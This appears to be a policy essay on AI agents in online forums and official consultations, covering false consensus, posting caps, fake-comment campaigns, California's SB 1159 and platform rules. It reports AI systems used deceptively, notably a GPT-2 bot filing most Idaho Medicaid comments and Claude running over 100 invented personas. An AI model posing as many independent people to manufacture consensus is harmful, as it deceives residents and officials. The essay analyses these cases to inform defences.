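False consensus is the appearance of wide agreement created by many accounts that one party controls. If every AI post has a label, readers know not to count the accounts as residents, but they may still assume that ten agents speak for ten residents, or that ten AIs have assessed the question independently. Agreement between independent sources is evidence, which is why imitating it persuades people. Suppose that three advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and that both answers were equally likely beforehand.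 If the advisers judge independently and all agree, the probability that they are right is 0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³), or about 93%. If they are copies of one adviser, the probability stays at 70%, no matter how many copies there are.

Exhaustion occurs when people stop replying because an answer takes them far more effort than it takes the AI. A resident might spend ten minutes correcting a claim about bus times, receive a polished response within seconds, and give up after the third round. An AI label may persuade her not to start, which spares her the effort but leaves the claim uncorrected.

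There is less evidence for exhaustion than for the other two harms. Møller and colleagues found that, for three of the four AI writing tools, people in groups that had the tool rated the replies they received lower. They suggest that AI text lowers the quality of later posts in a thread, even those by people who do not use the tools. But their participants were in ten-minute study discussions and had little opportunity to drift away as forum users do. The students in the Thanksgiving threads could leave and kept posting at the usual rate, but few people find Thanksgiving a tiring topic.

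### How a group changes as AI's share grows

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the proportion of AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, software paired the members at random and showed each pair the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. Each wrote a sentence describing it, then saw the other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. The human players earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some partners might be AI, but not which ones or how many.

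| AI's share of the group | People in the group | Similarity of final descriptions, compared with the all-human group | Who moved further towards the other's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 21 | 8.0% higher | Agents, but the difference could be chance |
| 33.3% | 16 | 23.1% lower | People |
| 50% | 12 | 14.5% lower | People |
| 75% | 6 | 4.3% higher | People |

The groups with the fewest agents (three) and the most (eighteen) both reached strong agreement, but the first settled on wording about a sitting rabbit and the second on triangles and squares. People in the eighteen-agent group agreed less with their group's final description than people in the three-agent group did. Players were generally less willing to adopt a sentence if they thought an AI had written it, but in the group that was three-quarters AI, they were more willing.

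In this game, people began to follow the agents more than the agents followed them when the share of AI members was somewhere between one in eight and one in three. Writing either figure into a forum's rules would be a mistake. Judging by the numbers of participants, Chen and colleagues appear to have run only one session at each proportion, so the personalities in one group could explain much of the result. The turning point also depends on the model. When they repeated the one-third condition with a weaker model, agreement rose above that of the all-human group. Finally, the players earned money by agreeing, whereas residents arguing about a high street have reasons to hold out.

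Another experiment suggests the opposite for groups that are half AI. In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) passed statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease around a grid of 25 positions. At each step, a new person or AI read the neighbouring statements, picked the one the group would most likely accept, and reworded it. After eight rounds, opinions varied less in the half-AI network (variance 0.20) than in the all-human network (0.45), and more neighbours agreed with one another.

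Gaubert and colleagues ran each of these two networks only once and call the results preliminary. Even if the difference is real, it is not clearly an improvement. Polarisation fell in the half-AI network partly because the statements denying a link between red meat and disease disappeared. A town forum could likewise become less divided by losing one side of the argument.

### When several agents agree

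These experiments varied AI's share of the group, but they do not show whether an argument becomes more persuasive simply because more agents repeat it. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. Everyone received the same prepared arguments in the same order, and only the number of agents delivering them differed.

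When the agents disagreed with the participants, people who faced three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one agent moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents were no more persuasive than three, and more of the people who faced five rejected the arguments. The groups were small, and the number of agents made a significant difference on only one of the two topics. But the researchers had told everyone that the agents were AI, so this is the best evidence that a false consensus can sway people even when every agent is identified as AI.

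In Lee and Lee (2026), *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, 127 people in Britain and the United States joined group chats with three agents. All three agents disagreed with some participants throughout. With others, one agent disagreed and two agreed. In the remaining chats, two agents began on the participant's side and switched one after the other, so the agents who disagreed went from a minority to a majority.

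On factual statements, opinions changed fastest and most when all three agents disagreed from the start. They changed 0.68 to 1.06 standard deviations more than in chats where the majority formed gradually. People who watched the agents change sides ended up 0.77 standard deviations more confident than people who faced a lone dissenter. On questions of value, such as policy preferences, the differences were small and inconsistent. Some participants became more resistant to changing their minds when the agents sounded repetitive or scripted. Three opponents presumably made more arguments than one, so this experiment separates the effect of the number of opponents from that of content less cleanly than Song and colleagues' experiment did.

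If these results carry over to a debate about a high street closure, a team of agents would have more influence on what residents believe about traffic than on whether they think the closure is fair.

People also defer to AI panels that give advice without arguing. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people predicted facts about strangers, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They answered once alone and again after advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70% of the time. Answers were more accurate with three AIs than with one on two of the three tasks (73.7% against 70.6% for income), and five AIs brought no further gain.

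Unanimity had a much larger effect than the size of the panel. When all three AIs contradicted a participant's first answer about income, the participant switched 84% of the time, compared with 44% when only two did. Switching was often sensible, because the AIs made partly different errors and were more likely to be right when they all agreed. But participants also gave up correct answers. When a participant was right and most of the panel was wrong, the participant kept the right answer in 60% of cases if the panel was split, but in only 21% if it was unanimous. An operator who runs ten agents can make them all agree without making them any more accurate.

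One principal's agents may start on different sides. Sasaki had 480 people discuss healthy eating with an AI that tried to persuade them. In three of the four groups, a second agent took part as a fellow listener. When this agent had chatted with the participant beforehand, attitudes changed by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale if it accepted the argument than if it held out. However, a persuaded agent did not change attitudes significantly more than having no second agent. Only the agent that held out had a clear effect relative to that baseline, reducing the change by 0.36 points.

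Experiments by Song and colleagues and by Tsuchiya and Baba both found that three AIs had an advantage over one, but five had none over three. If forums are similar, a rule allowing each principal three agents would leave most of the false consensus in place, and one dissenter, human or AI, might weaken it more than removing a few of the agents would.

### Malicious swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent warning about volume. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities, work towards a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Older bot networks could often be detected because the bots repeated one another, but a swarm could look like many unrelated people who happen to agree. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people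 update their opinions more on what their peers seem to think than on evidence.

They also expect saturation to harm people who are never deceived. If AI posts fill every feed, readers and ranking software may fall back on follower counts and verification badges to select posts. Celebrities and big brands would benefit, while ordinary participants would be seen less. Others might withdraw to private groups.

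Much of this is a forecast, and Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms are designed and what they reward. Their example from before generative AI suggests that posting more does not necessarily bring more influence. In 2016 a Russian organisation, the Internet Research Agency, ran a large covert campaign on Twitter, but only 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI removes limits that human labour placed on such campaigns. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) still described the full capabilities of swarms as "emerging rather than entrenched".

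Schroeder and colleagues do not propose a numerical cap. They want to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover:

- Platforms would monitor continuously for suspicious coordination, under public audit.
- Users could turn on filters that label or hide posts that probably come from a swarm.
- People could post anonymously after verification, and small subscription fees would make large numbers of accounts costly.
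- Platforms would discount artificial engagement when they rank posts and share revenue.
- A network of researchers and civil society groups would publish verified reports of incidents.

They would also allow clearly labelled AI agents to respond to a swarm, but only when someone has verified the manipulation, because too many defensive posts would also crowd out human ones.

Most of these measures are based on who is coordinating with whom, not on whether the posts are true, so platforms do not have to rule on every disputed claim. Mistakes are likely, however, because real grassroots campaigns also post in sudden bursts, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge.

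### Six ways to set a cap

Suppose 40 people each post once in a thread about the high street, and one operator runs 10 agents that each post three times. The agents have written 30 of the 70 posts, or 43%. The table shows how six kinds of limit would affect this thread. The hourly rate, the 10% share and the price are arbitrary. For the row on duplicates, suppose also that the agents' 30 posts contain only three different arguments.

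| Limit | AI's part of the thread | What the forum has to know |
|---|---|---|
| One post per account per hour | 30 of 70 posts (43%), after about two hours | When each account last posted |
| One post per account | 10 of 50 (20%) | Which account wrote each post |
| One post per principal | 1 of 41 (2.4%) | Which accounts have the same principal |
| AI may fill 10% of the thread | 4 of 44 (9.1%) | Which posts are by AI |
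| Ten cents per post | 30 of 70 (43%), if the operator pays $3 | Whether someone has paid |
| Merge AI posts that make the same argument | 3 of 43 (7.0%) | Which posts are by AI and which of them match |

Only the limit per principal requires the forum to know which accounts belong to the same principal. Software can enforce one post per account by reading the account name, but an operator with ten accounts can then post ten times. To hold that operator to one post, the forum has to find out that the same operator runs all ten accounts. A proof of personhood would be enough if it let the forum recognise two accounts as the same person's without identifying that person.

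The extra knowledge matters because the operator can get around a limit per account. He can open 20 more accounts, post once from each of the 30, and have 43% of the thread again. Under a limit per principal, new accounts gain him nothing unless he can hide the connection between them. This limit also gives him an equal voice in the thread, with one post in 41, the same share as each of the 40 residents.

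An hourly limit slows AI agents down and gives people time to answer, so it helps keep people from becoming exhausted, but it doesn't change the final proportion of AI to human posts. It would help most with an agent that replies within seconds every time someone posts.

A limit on AI's share of a thread directly restricts how much AI posts can crowd out human ones. If people have written *h* posts and AI may write a share *s* of the total, AI may write at most *h* × *s* / (1 − *s*) posts. With 40 human posts and a 10% share, that allows four AI posts. But someone still has to decide whose agents may write them. If the four posts are allocated first come, first served, the operator's agents can use them all and leave none for a resident who needs an agent to take part.

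The same formula bars AI from posting until nine people have posted, but AI may be most useful before then. In the Thanksgiving threads, students who received a reply within five minutes usually posted again, while most of those who received a later one had already left. In the threads without AI, nobody got a reply within five minutes. A forum could solve this by exempting AI replies to unanswered posts, as long as they do not argue for a side.

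Charging per post deters large operations more than small ones. At ten cents a post, 100,000 posts cost $10,000, but 30 posts cost only $3, which a retailers' association would hardly notice. Schroeder and colleagues' small subscription fee would also do little to deter a wealthy principal with only a few agents. Charges may also keep away residents who have no bank card or who resent paying to discuss their own street.

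Merging duplicate posts works for arguments but not for preferences, because forty residents who write "I support the closure" are each stating their own preference. A forum that merges their posts should therefore show how many people wrote them and count AI accounts separately. The software also has to match arguments that are worded differently, and it will sometimes merge two points that differ in an important detail.

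Any limit on the number of posts also needs a limit on their length. The AI that out-argued elite debaters wrote such long replies that it would have produced more than four fifths of the words even with an equal number of posts. The limit on posts should apply across the forum as well as within each thread, because an operator can post once in every thread, much as the Zurich accounts did.

A forum that can link accounts to principals would do best to limit each principal's posts across the whole forum and let readers hide AI posts. These two rules together address all three harms reasonably well. A forum that cannot link accounts has to rely on labels and a limit on AI's share of posts. These would reduce crowding out, but would do much less against an operator who conceals that his agents are AI.

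### Mass campaigns, people who need AI, and the single good post

People organise mass campaigns too. A residents' association might send its 500 members a paragraph to paste into the thread, which would bury other posts as thoroughly as a team of agents could. But each member has decided to take part, so the posts express the wishes of 500 people even though they all make the same argument. The operator's ten agents express only the operator's wishes. A limit per principal preserves this difference because it counts each member separately. If the association's own agents posted in the members' names without asking them, the association would be the only principal.

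The comparison does count against AI-only limits when the aim is to keep threads readable. A forum could allow everyone three posts per thread, whether they write the posts themselves or have an agent write them. It wouldn't need to find out who used AI, but it would still have to stop people from opening extra accounts.

Caps may also hurt people who depend on AI to speak. If the forum allows each person's AI agent one post but lets people write as often as they like themselves, the woman who cannot leave her home can have her agent state her worry about parking but not answer a neighbour's reply. Schroeder and colleagues accept that openly disclosed AI tools could help people who lack time or fluency in the language. The fair solution is to give her the same allowance as everyone else and count her own posts and her agent's together. A translation that she reads and sends herself should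 not count as an AI post.

A single very good post, such as one that points out a flaw in a council's traffic count, may change more minds than a hundred slogans. According to *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), one bot was enough to make people raise a greater variety of arguments, even when they knew it was an AI. A forum can therefore strictly cap AI posts and still get much of the benefit of AI participation.

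A cap on posts may not do much to limit AI's persuasiveness, because an operator who may post only once can still have a model write many drafts and post the most convincing, as the Zurich researchers did. But other participants would have only one post from that operator to read and check, and they could not mistake it for the opinion of ten people.

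## AI-written comments in official consultations

Officials notice how many comments a consultation receives, even though it is not a vote. Campaigners were already submitting millions of fake comments before language models could write a convincing letter.

### How public comment works in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs consultations on most federal rules. Agencies usually accept comments for 30 to 60 days, and anyone can send one, including companies, foreigners and people who leave out their names. After considering the comments, the agency has to explain its final rule.

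Courts also require the agency to answer significant comments, roughly those that, if correct, would give it a reason to change the rule. It doesn't have to answer every comment, or any that only expresses dislike of the rule. But if it ignores a serious objection, a court can reject the rule. In *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products* (1977), an appeals court refused to make a whitefish processor follow a rule on heating smoked fish, partly because the Food and Drug Administration had never answered the objection that so much heat would make whitefish impossible to sell.

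Counting comments would defeat the purpose of the consultation. Congress tells an agency which factors to weigh, such as health or cost, and the number of comments on each side is rarely one of them. People also choose whether to comment, so a count mostly measures which side organised better. Officials need to know who wrote a comment mainly when it reports a personal experience, such as a $9,000 bill for replacing a furnace.

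Officials still have reasons to care how many comments they receive. Agency heads answer to politicians, and a large number of objections may be an early sign of lawsuits, hostile hearings or a rule that people will refuse to follow. Members of local boards are often elected officials themselves. More comments also take more staff time, since someone has to find the ones that need an answer.

Some consultations ask multiple-choice questions, which makes it tempting to count the answers. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a press report on a University of Edinburgh study of a British consultation on vaping in October 2023. The health department judged 76% of the 118,756 responses fraudulent, and the fraudulent responses overwhelmingly opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If every fraudulent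 response had opposed them and nobody had noticed the fraud, support would have appeared to be about 19%. Sarwar (2026), in *AI bots are now trying to sabotage public health policies*, blames AI, but the researchers wrote of "automated/bot interference", which need not involve AI because a simple script can tick boxes.

### Net neutrality, Idaho and Southern California

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It received some 22 million comments and repealed the rules, saying it had not relied on comments without substance. New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that about 18 million of the comments were fake, so the total was almost useless as a measure of public opinion. A campaign funded by the broadband industry had spent $4.2 million to produce more than 8.5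 million of the fake comments, using real people's names without their consent. On the other side, a 19-year-old college student had sent 7.7 million comments under invented names.

In 2019, Idaho was seeking a federal waiver to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Max Weiss, a Harvard student, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model far weaker than those anyone can use today, on comments about earlier waivers. His bot then submitted 1,001 new comments, which made up 55% of the 1,810 received. People he asked to distinguish them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the government what he had done and withdrew them.

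The Southern California case is harder to judge. In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted on rules to encourage a switch from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. More than 20,000 emails opposed the rules. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. He later said that the platform had made "the ultimate difference", according to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*

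The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint from the Los Angeles Times, cites agency insiders who thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. But about 250 people also joined the meeting, many of them worried about costs, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The emails changed the outcome only if they swayed at least two members, which nobody has shown.

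Staff had grown suspicious of the emails. One thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. Several that appeared to come from different people had the same CiviClick address, though this is weak evidence, since advocacy platforms often send messages for people who have agreed to it. The district then contacted 172 of the named senders. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a comment and three knew nothing about it.

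Three of the five people who replied denied knowing about their comments. That is enough to justify an investigation, but five replies are too few to estimate how common the problem was. Even if the five were a random sample of all the senders, the share who knew nothing of their comments could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The sample was probably not random, because people who have just discovered a forged letter have more reason to reply.

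Nobody has established that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told Takemura that the company did not use AI in this campaign, though it offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. Planning Magazine reported in June 2026 that the district had not definitively concluded that the comments were AI-generated.

Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that in March, 22 officials asked the state attorney general and four district attorneys to open a formal investigation. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that supported the rules, sent the letter for them. As of early December, no prosecutor appears to have announced an investigation.

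A similar dispute has followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where regulators were considering when to enforce a rule against gas water heaters. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that at least 85 emails urging caution came from a software company that uses AI, and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid for them. The oil company Chevron gave the council about $150,000 in the quarter when the council campaigned, but neither has explained what the money was for. Ten people told the San Francisco Chronicle that they had never sent the comments filed in their names. Even a small number of emails could matter here, because staff noted what looked like local opposition and recommended a year's delay.

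### Stolen names, invented people and borrowed words

News reports tend to call all of these comments fake or AI-generated, which runs together three different practices.

Using a real person's name without consent wrongs that person as well as the agency. A permanent public record may show her opposing a rule she supports, and an official may write back to her about the comment. In North Carolina, two county commissioners answered emails about a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders knew nothing about the messages.

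An invented person harms no namesake, but deceives officials about how many people care and may supply them with experiences that nobody had.

People who use AI to word their own views deceive nobody about who they are or what they think, provided that they have read the text and agree with it. A British service called Objector scans planning applications for possible objections and drafts the resident's letter. The couple who designed it estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours trying to navigate the planning system. Critics reasonably fear that such services will give planners more work than they can handle, but the objections still belong to the residents.

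A campaign can mislead officials by using AI to hide coordination. Officials can tell that 500 identical letters were organised. If 500 people agree to send a campaign's letter and an AI rewords it for each of them, officials may think that they all came up with the same objection independently.

A ban on AI-written comments would fit these practices badly:

| Comments | Whose names they used | Whether AI wrote them | Whether a ban would apply |
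|---|---|---|---|
| Industry campaign on net neutrality | Real people's, without consent | No | No |
| Student's comments on net neutrality | Invented people's | No | No |
| Weiss's comments on Idaho | No real commenter's | Yes | Yes |
| Emails to the South Coast district | Real people's, at least three of whom deny knowledge | Disputed | Only if AI wrote them |
| A resident's letter drafted by Objector | The resident's own | Yes | Yes |

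A ban on AI-written comments would miss the largest known fraud and prohibit the resident's letter. A rule against false attribution would cover the cases in the first two rows and, if the denials are true, at least some of the South Coast emails, whatever software the campaigns used.

### Checks an agency can make

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed the problem in June 2021, before ChatGPT existed. It treated mass comments, computer-generated comments and falsely attributed comments as separate matters. Among other things, it recommended software that finds duplicates and suggested that agencies let people ask to have comments falsely filed in their names removed, or made anonymous, which keeps any useful argument in the file.

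Identity checks are the most direct defence against stolen and invented names. They also deter people who need to stay anonymous, though proof of personhood could reduce this effect by confirming that a commenter is real without revealing who she is. The South Coast district is considering some form of human verification.

An agency can, at little cost, email each commenter a link and count the comment only after the person clicks it. This catches a stolen name if the campaign gives the victim's real address, but a fraudster can supply addresses he controls and have software click the links. Timing also matters, because people who have just written a comment will expect the email. When the South Coast district contacted senders afterwards, only 3% replied. If it had discarded the comments of everyone who didn't reply, it would have thrown out many genuine comments along with the forged ones.

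Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information decides appeals over access to official information. TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) reports that the office now takes appeals only by web form or post, after receiving long, error-filled submissions written with AI. A form with a word limit makes the complaint easier to find, but staff pointed out that people can paste AI text into a form, and one worried about access for people who need other ways to apply. The office also charges €50 per appeal, which discourages bulk filing but would be hard to defend in a consultation meant to hear from everybody.

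Grouping similar comments suits consultations especially well, because the agency has to answer each argument only once. Officials don't need to know whether a person, a campaign or an AI wrote each version. As on a forum, the software has to recognise reworded arguments without hiding a comment that adds something new.

An agency can test whether a campaign's names are genuine by checking a sample rather than all 20,000, provided that people answer. If the 172 South Coast senders had been a random sample, all had replied, and 60% had denied involvement, the margin of error would have been about 7 percentage points. Getting enough replies may take telephone calls or visits, and some residents will dislike officials asking whether they wrote a letter. An agency that only wants to know how many residents support a rule would do better to survey a random sample of them, because 20,000 emails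 would not distort the result.

### Screening comments with AI

Agencies can also use AI to read the comments they receive. In 2025 the British government tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. It sorts responses into themes, which officials then check. This can save weeks of work, and putting a response in the wrong group does the commenter little harm if someone corrects the mistake.

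Trying to detect which comments an AI wrote is riskier. Suppose 20,000 people write their own comments and a detector wrongly flags 1% of them. If the agency sets those comments aside, it ignores 200 people who did nothing wrong, and they would have good reason to distrust the next consultation. The detector would also flag comments from people who used AI to express their own views. An agency could reduce the damage by using flags only to decide which comments officials examine more closely, and by publishing how it screened the comments.

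### California's SB 1159

The South Coast case helped produce a new California law, SB 1159. The Assembly passed it 74 to 0 and the Senate approved the final version 37 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026). The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027, like most California laws signed that year.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) does three main things:

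- It excludes AI systems from the "persons" and "members of the public" who may take part under the state's laws on rulemaking, open meetings and public records.
- It prohibits anyone from knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a natural person submitted information to a government agency or otherwise dealt with it.
- It lets people use AI for their own participation, including as assistive technology, if the volume and frequency are "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person".

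The first provision may change little. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection observed in *SB 1159* (2026), its analysis of the bill, that no government agency treated AI systems as people anyway. The prohibition is more useful because it targets false claims that a person took part, including those made with stolen names and probably invented ones. But it applies only where someone used AI, so it would not have covered the net neutrality campaigns, or CiviClick's if Clevinger's denial is true.

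The committee added the permission for people to use AI to protect those whom a disability would otherwise keep from taking part. The permission protects a resident who sends one AI-drafted letter, but it does not define how many comments count as ordinary participation, and some people already speak on every item at every council meeting. The First Amendment Coalition, a group that defends free speech and open government, also feared that the bill would deter reporters who use AI to send records requests to many agencies at once.

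It also objected that an agency could declare a commenter to be an AI and ignore her. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, added that officials could hardly judge this accurately without intruding on people's privacy, and that Californians may comment at local public meetings under an alias. The law allows agencies to check for AI with tools that developers must provide under another state law. The committee describes these tools as detecting AI-made images, audio and video, so they would be of little help with a written comment.

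The section containing the prohibition also sets no penalty, so prosecutors may have to rely on other laws, such as those against fraud or identity theft. In New York, three companies that had supplied net neutrality comments agreed in 2021 to pay more than $4 million, but the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies behind the campaign had known about the fraud. California's law covers only people who act knowingly, so a client who pays for 20,000 letters without asking whether the people named in them agreed may avoid liability, unless legislators also require campaigns to keep proof of each person's agreement.

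In 2024, the US House passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act, which covers how federal agencies should handle mass and computer-generated comments. The Senate did not pass it before that Congress ended in January 2025.

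## Rules of platforms, communities and AI developers, and their enforcement

A website can remove an account without a new law or proof in court, so most of the rules that AI participants face come from site owners and volunteer moderators. The table compares four large platforms with four communities that restrict AI more tightly.

| Site | Who must disclose AI | May people post AI-written text? | Limits on automated posting | Penalty |
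|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Operators of permitted bots | Yes, unless a community forbids it | General spam rules | Restrictions on accounts that fail a human check; removal of harmful bots |
| Facebook | People who post realistic AI images, video or audio, but not text | Yes, without a label | General spam rules | Less reach; wider restrictions for repeat offenders |
| X | Operators of automated accounts, who must also name themselves | Yes | One automated reply per interaction, and only to people who have invited it | Removal from search results, or suspension |
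| LinkedIn | People who post deceptive AI images or recordings, but not text | Yes, but users can report it as "AI slop" | No unauthorised automated commenting | Removal of posts or restriction of accounts |
| Wikipedia's talk pages | Bot operators | Only if the reasoning is their own | Bots may do only approved tasks | Editors discount or hide the comment; administrators can block the account |
| Stack Overflow | Nobody, since AI text is not allowed | No, not even to reword an answer | No AI answers at all | Deletion or suspension |
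| Hacker News | Nobody, for the same reason | No, not even AI-edited comments | No AI comments at all | Moderators can hide comments and ban accounts |
| LessWrong | Anyone who posts substantial AI text | Yes, if they check and mark it | Moderators screen newcomers' posts | Rejection of the post |

### Reddit, X, Facebook and LinkedIn

Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced its rules on March 25, 2026, under the heading "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". Permitted bots carry an [App] label. If an account behaves suspiciously, Reddit may ask for evidence that a person is behind it, but it promised that this would be rare, according to Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. Reddit also removes about 100,000 accounts a day, and was already doing so before the announcement, as PPC Land (2026) notes in a correction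 to its own report.

The [App] label shows that an account is automated, but not whose it is. Reddit used to label the content that apps posted, but since March 31 the label has appeared on the account's profile instead, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Someone who reads a thread without opening any profiles may therefore not see it.

Huffman chose not to restrict AI-written posts across the site and left the matter to each community, so r/changemyview can keep its stricter rule. He called AI "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". His decision protects people who need help with writing, but also the campaigner who approves forty of his agent's replies in a minute, because a person is behind his account.

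X's rules for bots are much stricter. X requires an automated account to carry an "Automated" label, name its operator in its profile and link to a human-managed account. Under X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, operators need written approval before running an AI reply bot. The bot may reply only to people who have invited contact, only once per interaction, and must stop when asked. Operators may not post near-identical messages from several accounts. X also forbids developers to infer users' politics, religion or ethnicity, which would have ruled out the profiling in the Zurich experiment.

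X therefore has a rule on naming the principal, a limit on volume, and something close to a rule that AI may argue only when asked. These limits apply mainly to replies, so an agent that follows the other rules may still start its own threads about closing the high street and argue persuasively in them.

X has enforced its rules in ways that suit its business. In February 2026 it restricted automated replies sent through its API, the channel that software uses to post, but exempted enterprise customers (PiunikaWeb, 2026). In July it removed 42,000 chatbot accounts, and its head of product, Nikita Bier, said that X's core value was "providing an authentic pulse on humanity" (The News International, *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users*, 2026). A month later X opened an official route for companies' automated response agents (Hutchinson, *X launches API for business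 chatbot accounts*, 2026). The two decisions are compatible, since a customer who asks a shop a question has invited the reply, but X evidently objects more to bots it has not approved than to bots in general.

X is also testing automatic labels that show whether AI helped make a post and explain how. In *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (2026), Hutchinson reports that the explanations should make it easier for users to dispute a label, and that X wants to use their objections to improve its detection. It is unclear whether the labels will cover written posts as well as pictures and video.

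Since December 2, 2026, Facebook has stopped recommending posts with realistic AI-generated visuals or audio unless their creators label them, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Creators can add the label or ask for a review, and repeated failures to label lead to restrictions on the whole profile or page. In April, Meta's help page still said that images needed no label. The December rule extended the requirement to photorealistic images, but not to text. Facebook will therefore limit the reach of an unlabelled, realistic AI picture of a traffic jam on the high street, but not of forty AI-written comments describing one. This is probably partly because many image generators attach a mark that software can detect, while a short comment pasted into a text box usually has none.

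LinkedIn once encouraged members to write with its own AI tools. In summer 2026 it began to remove AI publishing features (Kitson, *LinkedIn regrets its own AI tools*, 2026) and added a button for reporting a post that "seems like AI slop" (low-quality AI content). In November it also took action against AI-generated comments (Hutchinson, *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments*, 2026). Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, had estimated in July that AI wrote more than 40% of long posts on the site (Slashdot, *LinkedIn Fights AI Slop, Now 40% of Its Long-Form Posts*, 2026).

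The wording of LinkedIn's button combines two complaints, that an AI wrote the post and that the post is bad. Readers can judge whether a post is bad, but they are much less reliable at telling whether an AI wrote it. Some will also press the button because they dislike the author or the opinion.

### Communities that want people's own words

Wikipedia's editors settle disputes on talk pages by weighing arguments, so a page of generated text takes up volunteers' time even if nobody holds the views in it. In early 2025 they agreed that administrators, and editors who sum up discussions, may discount, strike out or collapse comments that an AI has obviously generated. They made an exception for comments in which the reasoning is the editor's own and an AI has only refined the wording, because some people are not fluent in English or have learning disabilities.

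Wikipedia has separate rules for bots. An operator needs approval before running one, must be identifiable from the bot's page, and is responsible for its edits. TomWikiAssist had no approval, so volunteers could block it without judging the quality of its articles.

Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, within a week of the chatbot's release. Its moderators said that the answers were often wrong but looked right, and that people could produce them faster than volunteers could check them. The site later extended the ban to all generative AI, including its use to reword answers.

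The guidelines of Hacker News, a discussion site for people in technology, prohibit generated or AI-edited comments because the site is for conversation between humans. This reason will still apply as models improve, whereas Stack Overflow's complaint about accuracy is already much weaker because AI coding tools are far more reliable than they were in 2022. Its complaint about checking remains, since even good answers take time to verify.

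LessWrong, a forum with many readers who work on AI safety, adopted a detailed policy in March 2025 after its moderators received a stream of poor AI-written posts from newcomers. It asked authors to spend at least a minute on every 50 words of AI text, verify its claims and add something of their own. A 2026 revision requires authors to put text that an AI wrote or substantially revised in a marked block. The 2025 policy refused AI agents ordinary membership but made an unusual exception, allowing an agent to submit little-known information without a human co-author if it had good reason to think the information would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

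Wikipedia's editors should accept a comment that the dyslexic man dictates to an AI, because the reasoning is his. LessWrong would accept it if it were marked as AI-written. Hacker News and Stack Overflow would reject it, even though he means every word. A site can defend rejecting it if its users have plenty of other places to talk, but rejection is harder to defend if the site is a town's only forum.

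### What AI developers forbid

A developer can sometimes see information that a moderator cannot, including an agent's instructions and the other accounts its operator runs. Most large developers also have rules on political use, but these rules differ on whether honest persuasion is acceptable.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, as well as spam, impersonation and deceit. Read literally, the ban on lobbying would stop a residents' association from having an OpenAI agent urge councillors to close the high street, even if the agent were accurately labelled. OpenAI may not enforce the ban against such a small campaign, but the association could not be sure of that.

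Anthropic had a similar ban on campaign and lobbying material until September 2025, when it began allowing ordinary political writing but continued to forbid deception, voter targeting and fake grassroots movements. Its policy also forbids using the model to convince people that they are talking to a human. Google's policy forbids deceptively claiming that a human alone created AI content. Both companies thus come closer to banning manipulation than to banning persuasion.

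Developers catch some violations. *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 invented personas on X and Facebook. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when each one should like, share or reply to a post. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the service. A moderator on either platform would have seen at most some of the personas, and would have had to work out that one operator controlled them all.

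A developer's policy does not determine what its model will do when asked. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI models readily campaigned on political subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Developers also cannot monitor a freely downloadable model running on the operator's own computer. MJ Rathbun's operator divided his agent's work among several companies' models, which showed another limit on enforcement.

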